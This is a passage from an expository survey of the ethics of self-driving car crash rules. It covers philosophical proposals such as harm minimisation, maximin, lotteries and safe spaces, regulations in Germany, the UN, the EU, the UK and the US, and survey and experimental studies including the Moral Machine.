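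The usual objection is that the same reasoning would oblige the surgeon to cut up the healthy young man. Nyholm describes a traffic example from Noah Goodall. A car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. The rider with the helmet is more likely to survive, so a harm-minimising car hits that rider, who is worse off for having been careful. Designers could program the car to ignore helmets. This would accept more harm in this crash, perhaps in the hope that more riders will wear helmets if doing so never makes them a target.

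Even somebody who cares only about reducing harm might not want cars that minimise harm in each crash. The legal scholar Jeffrey Gurney argues that utilitarians would want a car to calculate the best result in every crash. Nyholm replies that a clever utilitarian might prefer cars that protect their passengers. If people are afraid to ride in a car that might sacrifice them, they will keep driving themselves, and more people may die.

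### One setting for everybody or one for each owner

Jason Millar thinks a car should act as a proxy for its owner's moral outlook, so owners should choose how it behaves in a crash. Giuseppe Contissa and colleagues propose an "ethical knob" that whoever is using the car can turn to their preferred setting. In the example, the knob could control how much the passenger's life counts compared with a stranger's. If the passenger counts $w$ times as much, the car swerves when

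$$0.6 + 0.05w < 0.8,$$

which means when $w$ is less than 4. A strict passenger-first car goes straight, because it won't accept any extra danger to its passenger for the sake of people outside.

Letting people choose their cars' crash settings may make it easier to hold them responsible for what the cars do. Patrick Lin calls giving people this choice a "terrible idea" because some might choose settings that reflect racist views. Nyholm suggests a compromise in which the law sets limits for everybody but lets people choose settings that are more altruistic than it requires.

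Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller object that free choice would leave nearly everybody worse off. Their argument uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but if everyone does so, they all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. To see how this could happen with cars, suppose each car has the same small chance, $r$, of meeting a crash in which it must kill either its one passenger or two people outside, and everybody is equally likely to be one of the people outside. Each owner's risk of death then depends on their own choice and everybody else's.

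| | Other cars minimise harm | Other cars protect their passengers |
|---|---|---|
| This owner's car minimises harm | $r$ | $3r$ |
| This owner's car protects its passenger | 0 | $2r$ |

An owner who chooses the selfish setting cuts their own risk by $r$, whatever the other owners do. But if everyone chooses it, each person's risk is $2r$, twice what it would be if all the cars minimised harm. Gogoll and Müller think even well-meaning owners would switch once they noticed others taking advantage of them. Their solution, which Bracanović quotes in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, is for the government to impose a single setting: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" Surveys find that people want other people's cars to minimise harm but want their own cars to protect them.

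Gogoll and Müller's argument is a good one against letting owners choose, but a weaker one for harm minimisation. Any mandatory rule would end the prisoner's dilemma, including a rule that cars must always brake in a straight line. To show that harm minimisation is the best mandatory rule, Gogoll and Müller need everybody to face roughly the same risks, but people who always walk or cycle face different ones. Hübner and White also object that the argument ignores how involved each person is in the danger, which may affect that person's rights. Nyholm objects that the argument starts from self-interest, which doesn't provide the moral reason people will want for what the car did in a crash.

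Bracanović rejects selfish settings because they aren't impartial, and mandatory ones because they take moral decisions away from individuals and use some people merely as a means of saving others. He imagines a committee that can freeze time just before a crash and debate at leisure whom to sacrifice. Its choice would still be wrong, he says, because nobody has asked the victims. He also thinks utilitarians should worry about the fear a mandatory setting would cause, as they would about a lottery that picked healthy people to kill for their organs. He proposes that cars have no rules for choosing one human life over another.

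The objection about using people as a means doesn't apply to the example, because the cyclist's death does nothing to save the pedestrians. The objection about fear is more serious, though it depends on how people would react. Even a car with no ethics setting follows a rule if it brakes in its lane, and that rule places the danger on the people in front of it.

### Protecting the worst-off person

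Derek Leben proposed his maximin rule in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). He takes the idea from the political philosopher John Rawls, who argued that fair rules are those people would agree to behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would turn out to be. Rawls thought that people in this position would want the worst-off person to do as well as possible, in case they were that person. In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben defends the same principle for other machines, such as search and rescue drones, and treats morality as a way of getting self-interested creatures to cooperate.

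The car compares only the lowest chance of survival under each action. In the example, this is 0.6 if it goes straight and 0.4 if it swerves, so it goes straight, even though more people are likely to die than if it swerved.

Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) gives a more extreme case. A car can brake and hit four pedestrians, leaving each with a 0.05 chance of survival, or it can hit a wall, leaving its passenger with a 0.01 chance. Under maximin, the car hits the pedestrians, so nearly four people would be expected to die instead of about one. If the two chances were swapped, the car would hit the wall. A car's estimates could easily be wrong by more than 0.04, so an error in the data could decide whether it hits the pedestrians or the wall.

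Leben adds a tie-breaker that is not in Rawls. If the lowest chances of survival are equal, the car removes that figure from the lists and compares the next lowest, and if everything is tied it chooses at random. The way the code removes tied figures determines whether the number of people affects the choice. Suppose the passenger and all four pedestrians would each have a 0.05 chance of survival if the car hit them. If the car removes every 0.05 at once, only equal figures remain, and it chooses at random between hitting four people and hitting one. If it removes one 0.05 from each list at a time, three more remain on the list for hitting the pedestrians, so it spares them.

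Leben answers three objections to the rule. The first is that it ignores how many years of life each person has left. He says designers could include this, although the car would need health information about everyone on the street. The second is that people might take fewer precautions, since the rule favours whoever is most likely to die. He replies that such crashes are rare and that a seat belt or helmet helps in all the others. The third is that the results can be counterintuitive. He admits this but thinks it is true of any moral rule that a machine follows consistently.

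The problem is worse than the third reply implies. If there were a hundred pedestrians in the lane instead of two, each with the same 0.4 chance of dying, maximin would still require the car to hit them. About forty people would die to spare one cyclist a slightly higher chance of death. It is hard to believe that people behind a veil of ignorance would agree to that, since almost all of them would be pedestrians.

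Keeling disputes this part of the theory in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), arguing that Leben misreads Rawls and that maximin is not the rational choice behind the veil anyway. In the original example, someone with an equal chance of being any of the four people has a 0.2 chance of dying if the car goes straight and about a 0.16 chance if it swerves, so anyone who simply wants to live should choose swerving.

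Keeling's argument uses a standard assumption about rational choice called the Archimedean property. If somebody prefers $C$ to $B$ and $B$ to $A$, then there is some probability $\varepsilon$ greater than 0, perhaps a tiny one, such that

$$B \prec \varepsilon A + (1-\varepsilon)\,C.$$

The symbol $\prec$ means "is worse than", and the right-hand side is a gamble that gives $A$ with probability $\varepsilon$ and $C$ otherwise. For example, if $A$ is death, $B$ is a broken leg and $C$ is perfect health, a small enough risk of death is worth taking to avoid a certain broken leg. People take risks like this whenever they have minor surgery. Somebody who follows maximin looks only at the worst result, so they refuse the gamble however small $\varepsilon$ is. Leben could reply that people should be unusually cautious when their lives are at stake, but he would need to explain why they should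 be so much more cautious about being the cyclist than about being one of a hundred pedestrians.

### Drawing lots

Some philosophers think that adding up lives is unfair, since each person has only one life to lose. Katharina Rasmussen's *Should the Probabilities Count?* (2012), cited in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the view that somebody who can save either one person or many should toss a coin or hold some other lottery, so that the one person also has a chance of being saved.

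In the example, a fair coin would give each pedestrian a 0.2 chance of dying, the cyclist 0.3 and the passenger 0.025. A weighted coin that sent the car straight 60 per cent of the time would give each pedestrian and the cyclist the same 0.24 chance. Leben's rule leaves each pedestrian with a 0.4 chance, so before the draw the worst-off person would be much safer with the weighted coin. Somebody who cares most about the worst-off person therefore has a reason to use lotteries all the time, not only to break ties.

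The weighted coin leads to more expected deaths, 0.74 compared with 0.65 if the car always swerves. Fairness may justify the extra deaths when the difference is this small, but hardly when a fair coin would send the car into a hundred people half the time. It would also be difficult to explain to a bereaved family that the car had picked its victim at random.

### Staying in lane

Lawlor argues that a car should not swerve to save the people in its path if this puts anybody else at risk, even if it is permissible for the bystander in the trolley problem to turn the trolley. In one of his cases, seven adults are waiting to cross a road. The first judges the traffic correctly and runs safely into the far lane. Five follow too late and end up in front of the car, while the seventh stays on the pavement. The car can brake but still hit the five, swerve one way and hit the first runner, or swerve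 the other way and hit the person on the pavement.

A harm-minimising car would have no reason to hit the runner rather than the person on the pavement, since one person dies either way. Yet driving onto the pavement seems much worse. Lawlor explains this with the idea of safe spaces, such as pavements, pedestrian crossings and traffic islands. He extends the idea to anyone who is where they are allowed to be, including the first runner. Otherwise, five reckless people could run into the road and get a careful person killed.

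Lawlor avoids making the rule depend on blame. A car can't detect whether somebody stepped into the road or a gust of wind blew them there. In another of his cases, a motorcyclist jumps a red light with a passenger on the back, and the car can avoid them only by hitting a cyclist. The passenger has done nothing wrong, but Lawlor thinks the motorcyclist is responsible for keeping that passenger safe, and the car is responsible for not driving into the cycle lane.

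The inside of the car is a safe space too, so a car should not drive its passenger off a cliff to save pedestrians who run in front of it. It also should not endanger its passenger by blocking another car that is heading for the pavement. Safe spaces limit what a car may do to save people, but they don't require it to make those spaces as safe as possible.

In the example, Lawlor's car goes straight. His rule is easy to understand, gives careful people some control over their own safety, and needs much less information than maximin or harm minimisation. But it becomes very demanding when the risk of swerving is small. In his own version of Nyholm and Smids's truck case, a car that stays in its lane has a 90 per cent chance of a collision, which would give each of its five passengers a 40 per cent chance of dying. If it swerves, a pedestrian has a 1 per cent chance of dying. Lawlor still thinks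 the car should not swerve, although staying in its lane leads to 1.8 expected deaths and swerving to 0.01.

Lawlor defends this with a version of Transplant in which the surgeon could save five patients by a procedure that has a 1 per cent chance of killing the young man. Doing it without his consent would still be wrong. But a car can't ask a pedestrian for consent, as the surgeon can ask the young man, so the comparison is less helpful than it looks. Lawlor allows a car to impose a "negligible" risk, which he says must be far below 1 per cent, but he doesn't give a figure, which an engineer would need.

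The idea of safe spaces also doesn't settle what the car should do if its brakes fail while the two pedestrians in the example are on a crossing, because they and the cyclist are then all where they should be. Lawlor's rule still sends the car straight on, but only because it treats steering into somebody as worse than failing to steer away from somebody else.

### What an empty car may refuse to do

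A car that stays on course and hits the pedestrians harms them, just as it would harm the cyclist by swerving. Foot's tram driver is in the same position and will run somebody over either way. The distinction between doing and allowing harm therefore doesn't decide between the car's two options, although the preference for staying on course may sound like that distinction.

Woollard explains in *The New Trolley Problem* where the distinction does matter. In her example, Bob is driving to hospital with a snakebite that will kill him without quick treatment. He may not push a boulder out of his way if it will roll down a slope and crush somebody. But if the boulder is already rolling, he need not stop to block it with his car. In her view, people's bodies and belongings are their own, so Bob may not crush somebody else to save himself, and nobody may make him give up his life to save theirs.

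A person can often refuse to make a large sacrifice for a stranger, but Woollard sees little reason to give an empty self-driving car the same permission, because it has no life to lose. Keeling had argued that requiring a car to ram a skidding motorcyclist to save a crowd would be too demanding. *The New Trolley Problem* replies that, if ramming him is permissible at all, requiring it of an empty car may not be too demanding, provided that the law protects the people who build and own the car and the engineering isn't too difficult.

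On Woollard's theory, using a car as a shield for other people is harder to justify when it has passengers, because doing so would harm them rather than just ask them to be brave. This brings the problem closer to the footbridge case. It follows that a car should take more risks with itself when nobody is inside, a useful rule for designers that is missing from the other proposals. The main difficulty is that Woollard thinks society may have to decide, partly by convention, when a car's behaviour counts as somebody's action. Until it does, her theory cannot settle many of the cases in between.

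### Who should decide, and whether to brake

Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair argue in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025) that the public has to decide whom cars save, but not by simply turning survey results into law. They borrow a method that gives a policy more support the more it agrees with both public opinion and established moral theories, and they add human rights as a tie-breaker. For example, surveys give mixed results on whether to favour the young, Kantians object to any distinction between people, and utilitarians may want to save those with more years ahead of them. The right not to suffer discrimination then breaks the tie in favour of ignoring age.

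Under their rules, cars should reduce risk, put humans first, disregard personal characteristics, save the greater number, obey traffic law, and avoid active interference and deliberate killing as far as possible. These rules can conflict. In the example, the car would swerve to save the greater number but go straight to avoid interfering. Paulo and Kirchmair call risk reduction the overarching principle, which helps resolve such conflicts, but the car then has to estimate how risky each option is.

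Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, replies from an engineer's point of view. He accepts that the public should have a say but thinks Paulo and Kirchmair overestimate the technology. Current systems can't reliably detect age, sex or social status, and sometimes can't count the people in front of them. They may still treat people unequally by accident. Children are harder for sensors to detect because they are small, the training data may contain too few examples of some groups, and an average test score can hide poor results for people of a particular height or skin colour. Hölzer therefore wants policymakers to decide how much unequal treatment is acceptable.

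He also has doubts about the method, because Paulo and Kirchmair don't explain how much weight public opinion should have against moral theory, and because human rights may be enough to rule out bad policies but not to choose among the rest. He thinks they accidentally reversed the result of a survey about saving the greater number, in which the large majority chose to treat both groups equally.

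Hölzer concludes that cars should brake by default rather than swerve. A swerving car may hit people it hasn't detected, and other drivers may react unpredictably. A car that leaves the road may lose grip, roll over or hit an obstacle. Braking avoids these risks and usually keeps the car within traffic law.

Braking in a straight line is a sensible rule for a car that can't estimate the risk of swerving, but Hölzer proposes it only until cars can handle that uncertainty well enough. If the figures in the example were reliable, more people would die if the car braked in a straight line than if it swerved. Nyholm notes that braking can also be a bad option when the road is slippery or heavy traffic is close behind. A manufacturer would find it easier to defend a car that braked than one that steered into somebody, and Hölzer works on driving ethics for Mercedes-Benz, though he wrote the paper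 as a doctoral student and gives the views as his own.

### What authorities have adopted

German lawyers discussed similar cases long before self-driving cars existed. In 1915, Josef Kohler imagined a driver who could not stop and could only choose which of several people to hit. In 1951, Hans Welzel imagined a railway official who diverts a runaway wagon from a full passenger train towards three workers. Both thought the person choosing should not be punished. However, excusing a person after a desperate decision is different from instructing a machine in advance to make that decision.

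Germany's transport ministry appointed an ethics commission to consider that second question. Its fourteen members included philosophers, lawyers, theologians and engineers, and worked for ten months, according to TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. The article's headline quotes commission member Christoph Lütge as saying, "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies".

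Three of the commission's twenty rules, published in 2017, deal directly with dilemmas. Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. Rule 8 states that nobody can standardise a true choice between one life and another, or program it in a way that is beyond ethical doubt. Rule 9 forbids distinctions based on personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also forbids "offsetting" victims against each other, and bars people who help create a traffic risk from sacrificing those who don't.

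Rule 9 nevertheless allows general programming that reduces the number of people hurt. This seems to contradict the ban on offsetting, and Bracanović quotes the commission's report as ruling out sacrificing one person to save several. The commission gives the familiar explanation that a rule made in advance may lower the risk for everybody equally, unlike picking out the cyclist once the crash has begun. Its members admitted that they had not fully agreed on this point, which matters most in the example. Somebody could use the code to defend a general policy of swerving when it saves lives, or to condemn swerving into a cyclist who had nothing to do with the danger.

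The 2021 German act on autonomous driving turned part of the code into law. Hölzer lists its three requirements for a car's accident-avoidance system:

- The system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must take their importance into account and give human life the highest priority.
- If it can't avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics.

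The act therefore forbids a car to favour a child over a pensioner, but it contains no explicit instruction about choosing between one person and two. The ban also creates a problem for rules that use survival chances. An older person is more likely than a younger one to die from the same impact, so a car that used age to make its estimates more accurate would be weighing people by age. To be sure of complying, designers would have to base the estimates on factors such as speed and angle of impact, which would make them less accurate.

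A UN regulation on automated lane-keeping systems, R157, is more specific about swerving. These systems drive the car while a person stays ready to take over. According to Hölzer, the car may swerve to avoid a collision only if swerving is at least as safe as braking for both its occupants and other road users, does not cause a collision with someone else in its new path, and does not force another vehicle to brake unmanageably hard. In the example, the second condition would rule out swerving into the cyclist, although the regulation does not apply there because it covers only roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited. Still, regulators have adopted something very close to Lawlor's rule.

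In 2020, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published 20 recommendations on the ethics of automated vehicles. The group doubted that regulators could lay down exactly what a car should do in every unavoidable crash, and recommended judging how the car distributes risk over all its driving. It also recommended that designers reduce the extra danger that pedestrians and cyclists face. These recommendations are not binding, but a 2022 EU regulation on approving fully automated vehicles is. Like Germany's rules, it bans weighing people by personal characteristics. It also forbids carmakers to put the lives of people inside the vehicle above those of people outside, so the car in the example may still go straight, but only for a reason other than its passenger's safety.

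The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 contains no rule for dilemmas and no specific ban on weighing age or sex in a crash. It requires the government to prepare safety principles designed to make approved vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to improve road safety overall. That standard is useful for judging ordinary driving, but careful drivers rarely face dilemmas and don't all make the same choice when they do. In a survey reported by the Rees Jeffreys Road Fund, people in the UK thought a car should break a road rule if this would minimise harm.

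Voluntary US federal guidance in 2016 asked companies to explain how they had handled ethical considerations, including conflicts between the safety of people inside and outside the car. Its 2017 replacement, also voluntary, left this out. Companies must report certain crashes to the federal government, but that requirement does not cover whom a car should hit. Australia's National Transport Commission also excluded ethics from a consultation on the safety of automated vehicles. Monash University replied that deciding how to let these vehicles onto the roads is itself an ethical question.

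### What companies have said

Mercedes made a statement in 2016 about putting passengers first and withdrew it after a week, according to Freewheeling's *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?* The article also quotes Joshua Greene, who thinks manufacturers have "little incentive to publicize their operating principles". People will criticise a company whether it is willing to kill its own passengers or would kill more people to save them.

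Google avoided the question in 2016, when its engineer Andrew Chatham said "we have yet to encounter one of these problems" and that the cars had never had to choose between a pram and a grandmother. But the cars did have an order of priorities. LexBlog reports that they tried first to avoid pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, and finally fixed objects. This is a sort of crash rule, and its advantage is that a car can often recognise the categories. Under this rule, a car would hit a parked van instead of a cyclist, but the rule doesn't settle the example, because the pedestrians and the cyclist are in the same category.

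## What surveys and behavioural experiments show about human judgement

A carmaker that expects criticism whichever crash rule it announces has good reason to find out what the public would accept. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan were among the first to ask, in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015). They ran six online surveys of people in the United States between June and November 2015. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and paid them 25 cents each. Each survey ended with an easy question about the traffic scene the participant had just considered, and the researchers excluded the roughly one in ten people who got it wrong.

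### The car people approve of and the car they would buy

| People | What they considered | What they answered |
|---|---|---|
| 182 | Killing one passenger or ten pedestrians | 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger |
| 451 | Killing one passenger to save between 1 and 100 pedestrians | 23% approved of saving one pedestrian this way, and approval rose with the number saved |
| 259 | The same choice with a relative also in the car | Median likelihood of buying, out of 100: 19 for a car that minimises deaths, 50 for one that protects its passengers |
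| 267 | Sharing 100 points among several crash rules | Median points for killing the passenger to save ten: 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars, 33 for their own |
| 376 | A law requiring the sacrifice | Average agreement below 50 out of 100 in every version |
| 393 | Buying a car with or without such a law | Median likelihood of buying, out of 100: 59 without the law, 21 with it |

Most people admired a car that would sacrifice its passenger to save ten strangers and were happy for other people to own one, but they were much less keen to buy one themselves, as Gogoll and Müller's prisoner's dilemma predicts. Imagining a relative in the car weakened their moral view but didn't reverse it. The usual remedy for such a dilemma is a law that binds everybody. The people in these surveys didn't want that law, though they objected less to one for software than to one for human drivers.

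Bonnefon and colleagues share Nyholm's concern that such a rule could cause more deaths than it prevents by putting people off self-driving cars. Even a short delay in adopting the cars could have this effect. Suppose self-driving cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year in some country, and a rule of minimising deaths in unavoidable crashes would prevent one more each year. Over twenty years the rule would save twenty people, about as many as the cars would save in a week. A law that imposed the rule but delayed the cars by a month would therefore lead to more deaths than it prevented over those twenty years.

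The argument depends on whether people would refuse to buy these cars, and the surveys are weak evidence that they would. Respondents rated how likely they were to buy a car just after imagining it killing them, in some versions along with their own child. Real buyers also think about price, convenience and how often the car crashes. Mechanical Turk workers are not a representative sample of Americans, and in 2015 hardly any of them had been near a self-driving car. Bonnefon and colleagues say that the gap reflects opinion at the very beginning of a public debate and may not last.

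### How the Moral Machine works

These surveys varied one or two features of a crash at a time. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, wanted to vary nine. That takes far more answers than an ordinary survey can collect, so they built a website that people would visit for fun. It opened in June 2016 and eventually ran in ten languages. Each session presents thirteen crashes in which a self-driving car cannot avoid killing somebody. For each crash, the visitor sees two pictures, one in which the car stays on course and one in which it swerves. A different group of one to five characters dies in each, and the visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer.

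The software draws the characters from a list of twenty, including a baby in a pushchair, doctors, athletes, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Twelve of the thirteen crashes test six contrasts, two crashes each: humans or pets, more characters or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit, and high or low social status. In every crash the software also picks at random which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one of the groups is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. The thirteenth crash is completely random. There are about 26 million possible scenarios, so hardly anyone sees the same one twice.

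Random assignment is what allows the researchers to separate nine preferences from one click. Over millions of choices the other features balance out, so the effect of age, for example, is just a difference between two probabilities:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{spared} \mid \text{young}) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{old})$$

For age, $\Delta P$ is the probability that visitors spared the young group minus the probability that they spared the old one. The difference was 0.49. One of the two groups always survives, so the two probabilities add up to 1, and visitors must have spared the young about 75 per cent of the time.

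A figure like this cannot show how many people hold a preference or how firmly they hold it. The result would be the same if half the visitors saved the young every time and the other half ignored age, or if everybody saved the young in three crashes out of four, but a regulator would be dealing with a very different public in each case.

### What the visitors chose

By December 2017, about 2.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website had made 39.6 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare. Their three strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and the young over the old. They also favoured people who were crossing legally, people of higher status, athletes over overweight people, and women over men. They had only weak preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course over swerving. They most often spared the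 baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman, and they spared criminals less often than dogs.

The sample is enormous but not representative, because it consists of people who found the website and chose to play. Most were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college. Only 27 per cent of those who gave their details were women. As a check, Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match Census Bureau figures for age, sex, income and education. The only result that changed much was the preference between passengers and pedestrians, which was already weak. Men and women, rich and poor, and religious and non-religious visitors also favoured the same side of every contrast.

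That is reassuring about age and sex, but reweighting can't correct for whatever makes people enjoy a game about who should die. The game also tells players who everybody is and who will die. Awad and colleagues accept that this is technologically unrealistic, but they left out uncertainty to keep the number of scenarios manageable. Their results therefore don't show how people would judge the trade-off in Nyholm and Smids's truck case, between a small chance of killing one person and a large chance of losing five.

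### Differences between countries

The researchers calculated the nine preferences separately for each of the 130 places with at least 100 visitors, then used a standard clustering method to group places with similar results, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster includes Latin America, France and some places with historical ties to France.

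People in the Eastern cluster favoured the young much less than people elsewhere did, while those in the Southern cluster favoured them more. People in the Southern cluster also had unusually strong preferences for women and for fit people, and a weaker preference for humans over pets. The method compares each country with the average, so people in an Eastern country can still favour the young.

Some of the variation follows social conditions that have nothing to do with cars. Visitors from countries with a stronger rule of law were less willing to spare jaywalkers, and those from countries with greater income inequality more strongly favoured high-status characters over low-status ones. Awad and colleagues take these correlations as a sign that the website measured something real despite its unrepresentative sample, which seems fair. But the correlations also make the answers less attractive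 as a source of rules. If people value an executive's life above a homeless person's because they live among great inequality, engineers have little reason to adopt that preference.

For a companion project, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) asked 70,000 people about three trolley dilemmas: the switch, the loop and the footbridge. In every country, people found sacrificing one person most acceptable in the switch case, less acceptable in the loop and least acceptable in the footbridge case. The share of people who accepted each sacrifice varied widely between countries. Acceptance was lower in countries where people find it hard to leave old relationships and form new ones. This may be because refusing to sacrifice anybody shows others that you are a loyal friend, which matters more when friends are hard to replace.

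The shared ordering suggests that the trolley problem comes from something basic in how people think, and isn't only a puzzle for Western philosophers. The verdicts could still be mistaken, since people all over the world also see the same optical illusions.

### What happens when people can choose equality

People who think a car should ignore sex can't say so on the Moral Machine website, because they have to choose one of two pictured outcomes. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested how much this restriction affects people's answers, using 2,352 people from samples designed to resemble the American and British populations. They asked about one feature at a time. For sex, half the people had to choose between a car that kills men to save women and one that kills women to save men. The other half could also choose a car that treats the two equally.

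People who had to choose whom to save gave much the same answers as the Moral Machine's visitors, and 87.7 per cent saved women over men. Among people who could also choose equal treatment, 97.9 per cent chose it for men and women, and about 80 per cent chose it for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most popular answer for every feature except the number of lives.

In a reply printed with the comment, the Moral Machine's creators objected that the third answer sounded kinder because, unlike the first two, it didn't contain the word "kill". They said it could just as accurately have described a car that kills children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had already tried a blunter version, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. With this wording, support for equality fell by at least 16 percentage points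 on half of the questions, but 92.6 per cent still wanted the car to ignore sex and 84.7 per cent wanted it to ignore status. A narrow majority preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

The reply also contained new data. After judging thirteen crashes, 585,531 visitors to the website saw a set of sliders, one for each feature, and could put a slider in the middle to treat both sides equally. The middle was the most common position for sex, fitness and status, but not for age, where visitors favoured saving the young, as they had in the crashes. This evidence is weaker than the number of visitors suggests, because each slider started at an estimate of the visitor's own preference, and many people leave a slider roughly where they find it. But the same pattern appeared among visitors who had moved the age slider.

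The results on age do conflict. Suppose a share $a$ of people always save the young, a share $b$ always save the old, and the rest decide on other grounds and so save the young half the time. Then $\Delta P$ is $a - b$. If 80 per cent of people ignored age, $\Delta P$ could be at most 0.2, but the Moral Machine found 0.49. Its unusual sample can't be the whole explanation, because Bigman and Gray got similar results from ordinary Americans and Britons when they offered only two answers.

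The results probably differ because participants are answering different questions under the two methods. A person can think that a car should not classify people by age and still save the child if forced to choose. In that case, the forced choice measures only how the person breaks a tie. That is a poor reason to build a car that identifies children in order to favour them, when most people would prefer one that ignores age. The two sides now largely agree that people want equal treatment regardless of sex, fitness and status. There is clear support for saving the greater number under every method.

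### From a majority's preference to a rule

Even a perfect survey of what people want would not settle what a car should do. Bigman and Gray ask readers to imagine a Moral Machine that made visitors choose between black and white pedestrians. The results might well show a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that cars should be programmed with it. They note that the US Constitution and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights both protect equal treatment. Such a right is meant to protect people even when the majority would rather not, as when the public would spare dogs before criminals, so the size of the majority is no argument against it.

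The rights objection is decisive against weighing people by race, sex or social status. It is less clearly decisive for age, because everybody who lives long enough is first young and then old. A rule that favoured the young would treat people equally over a whole life, which a rule favouring women would not. One can still reject a rule based on age, as Germany did when it banned weighing people by personal traits, but this requires an argument beyond a comparison with racism.

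Awad and colleagues say that policymakers should know what the public thinks but need not obey it. They don't claim that the majority is right, so Harris's complaint about governing by gut reaction is not quite fair to them. They asked the public because people may refuse to use cars whose rules they dislike. They predict a strong backlash when a self-driving car sacrifices a child, and say that a government that gives children no special status should prepare to explain why.

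The Moral Machine can't test that prediction about behaviour, because it asks what a car should do, not whether the visitor would ride in one. In their reply to Bigman and Gray, its creators wrote that nobody could yet record real consumer choices, so they had only hypothetical ones. The best evidence that dilemmas put people off is still the drop from 59 to 21 in the stated willingness of Bonnefon's respondents to buy. It shows that a car sounds like a bad purchase when it is described as one that would kill its owner in a dilemma, but not that customers would think about this if nobody brought it up.

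People may also object to the machine deciding at all. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, Dong, You and Li (2025) showed 254 people a dilemma in which the decision could sacrifice a pedestrian, and 269 people one in which it could sacrifice the driver. Both groups preferred to leave the decision to a human driver rather than an AI. If that attitude is common, no crash rule will satisfy everyone, and a carmaker would gain more by avoiding the impression that its cars choose victims than by choosing a particular rule.

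### Choices at the wheel

Psychologists have long suspected that people's answers about imaginary deaths don't reliably predict what they would do in real life. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* gives two possible reasons. Mental habits that suit everyday life may work badly in bizarre situations, and such situations may make people think in ways they normally wouldn't.

To make the situation feel less bizarre, Leon Sütfeld and colleagues put people in a virtual-reality driving simulator, on a two-lane road with an obstacle in each lane, so that they had to hit one. The obstacles were objects, animals and people. According to the summary in *Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026), drivers spared living things over objects, humans over animals, groups over individuals and the young over the old, much like visitors to the Moral Machine.

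Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, used a similar set-up with computer-generated people of different ages in groups of different sizes. Drivers mostly spared the larger group, and other features had a limited influence. The title is too strong, though, because someone who isn't a utilitarian can make the same choice. Foot wasn't one, and she thought that her tram driver, who also had to hit somebody either way, should steer towards the one person. Testing whether people are utilitarians requires a case like Transplant or the footbridge, where minimising deaths conflicts with other principles.

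Related simulator studies found that pavements and crossings can change whom drivers are willing to hit, which fits Lawlor's idea of safe spaces better than simply counting lives. Cecchini and colleagues also describe an experiment that compared written dilemmas, desktop video and full virtual reality, and found no significant difference in whom people sacrificed. This may mean that written surveys are better than their critics think, or that people treat a simulator as another hypothetical question because they know nobody will be hurt.

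### Real shocks

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, wanted participants to believe that their decision involved real harm. They first had Belgian students read ten trolley-type dilemmas and rate, from 1 to 5, how appropriate it was to sacrifice the few for the many. A week or two later, 192 of these students came one at a time to a laboratory, where they saw an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter said that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in twenty seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. A separate group of 83 students only read about the mice and said what they would do.

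No mouse got a shock, but the students didn't know that. Of those faced with real cages, 84 per cent pressed the button, while 66 per cent of those who only imagined the cages said they would. The hypothetical answers correctly indicated that most people would press it, but understated how many.

The written answers did worse at predicting individuals' choices. Among students who imagined the mice, each extra point on the five-point scale multiplied the odds of choosing to press the button by 2.14. Among those who faced the mice, the figure was 1.35, too small to distinguish from no effect. Still, students who had approved of sacrificing the few in their written answers pressed the button faster, doubted themselves less and felt less uncomfortable. Scores for psychopathy and empathy, which often go with particular answers to written dilemmas, did not predict who pressed the button.

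Several psychologists objected to the conclusion that answers to trolley questions are a poor guide to conduct. Bialek (2019) thought many critics of these questions had assumed this conclusion in advance. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford pointed out that they had already compared hypothetical and real choices, without mice. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) replied that with 192 students they had a 97 per cent chance of detecting a link as strong as the one in the hypothetical group.

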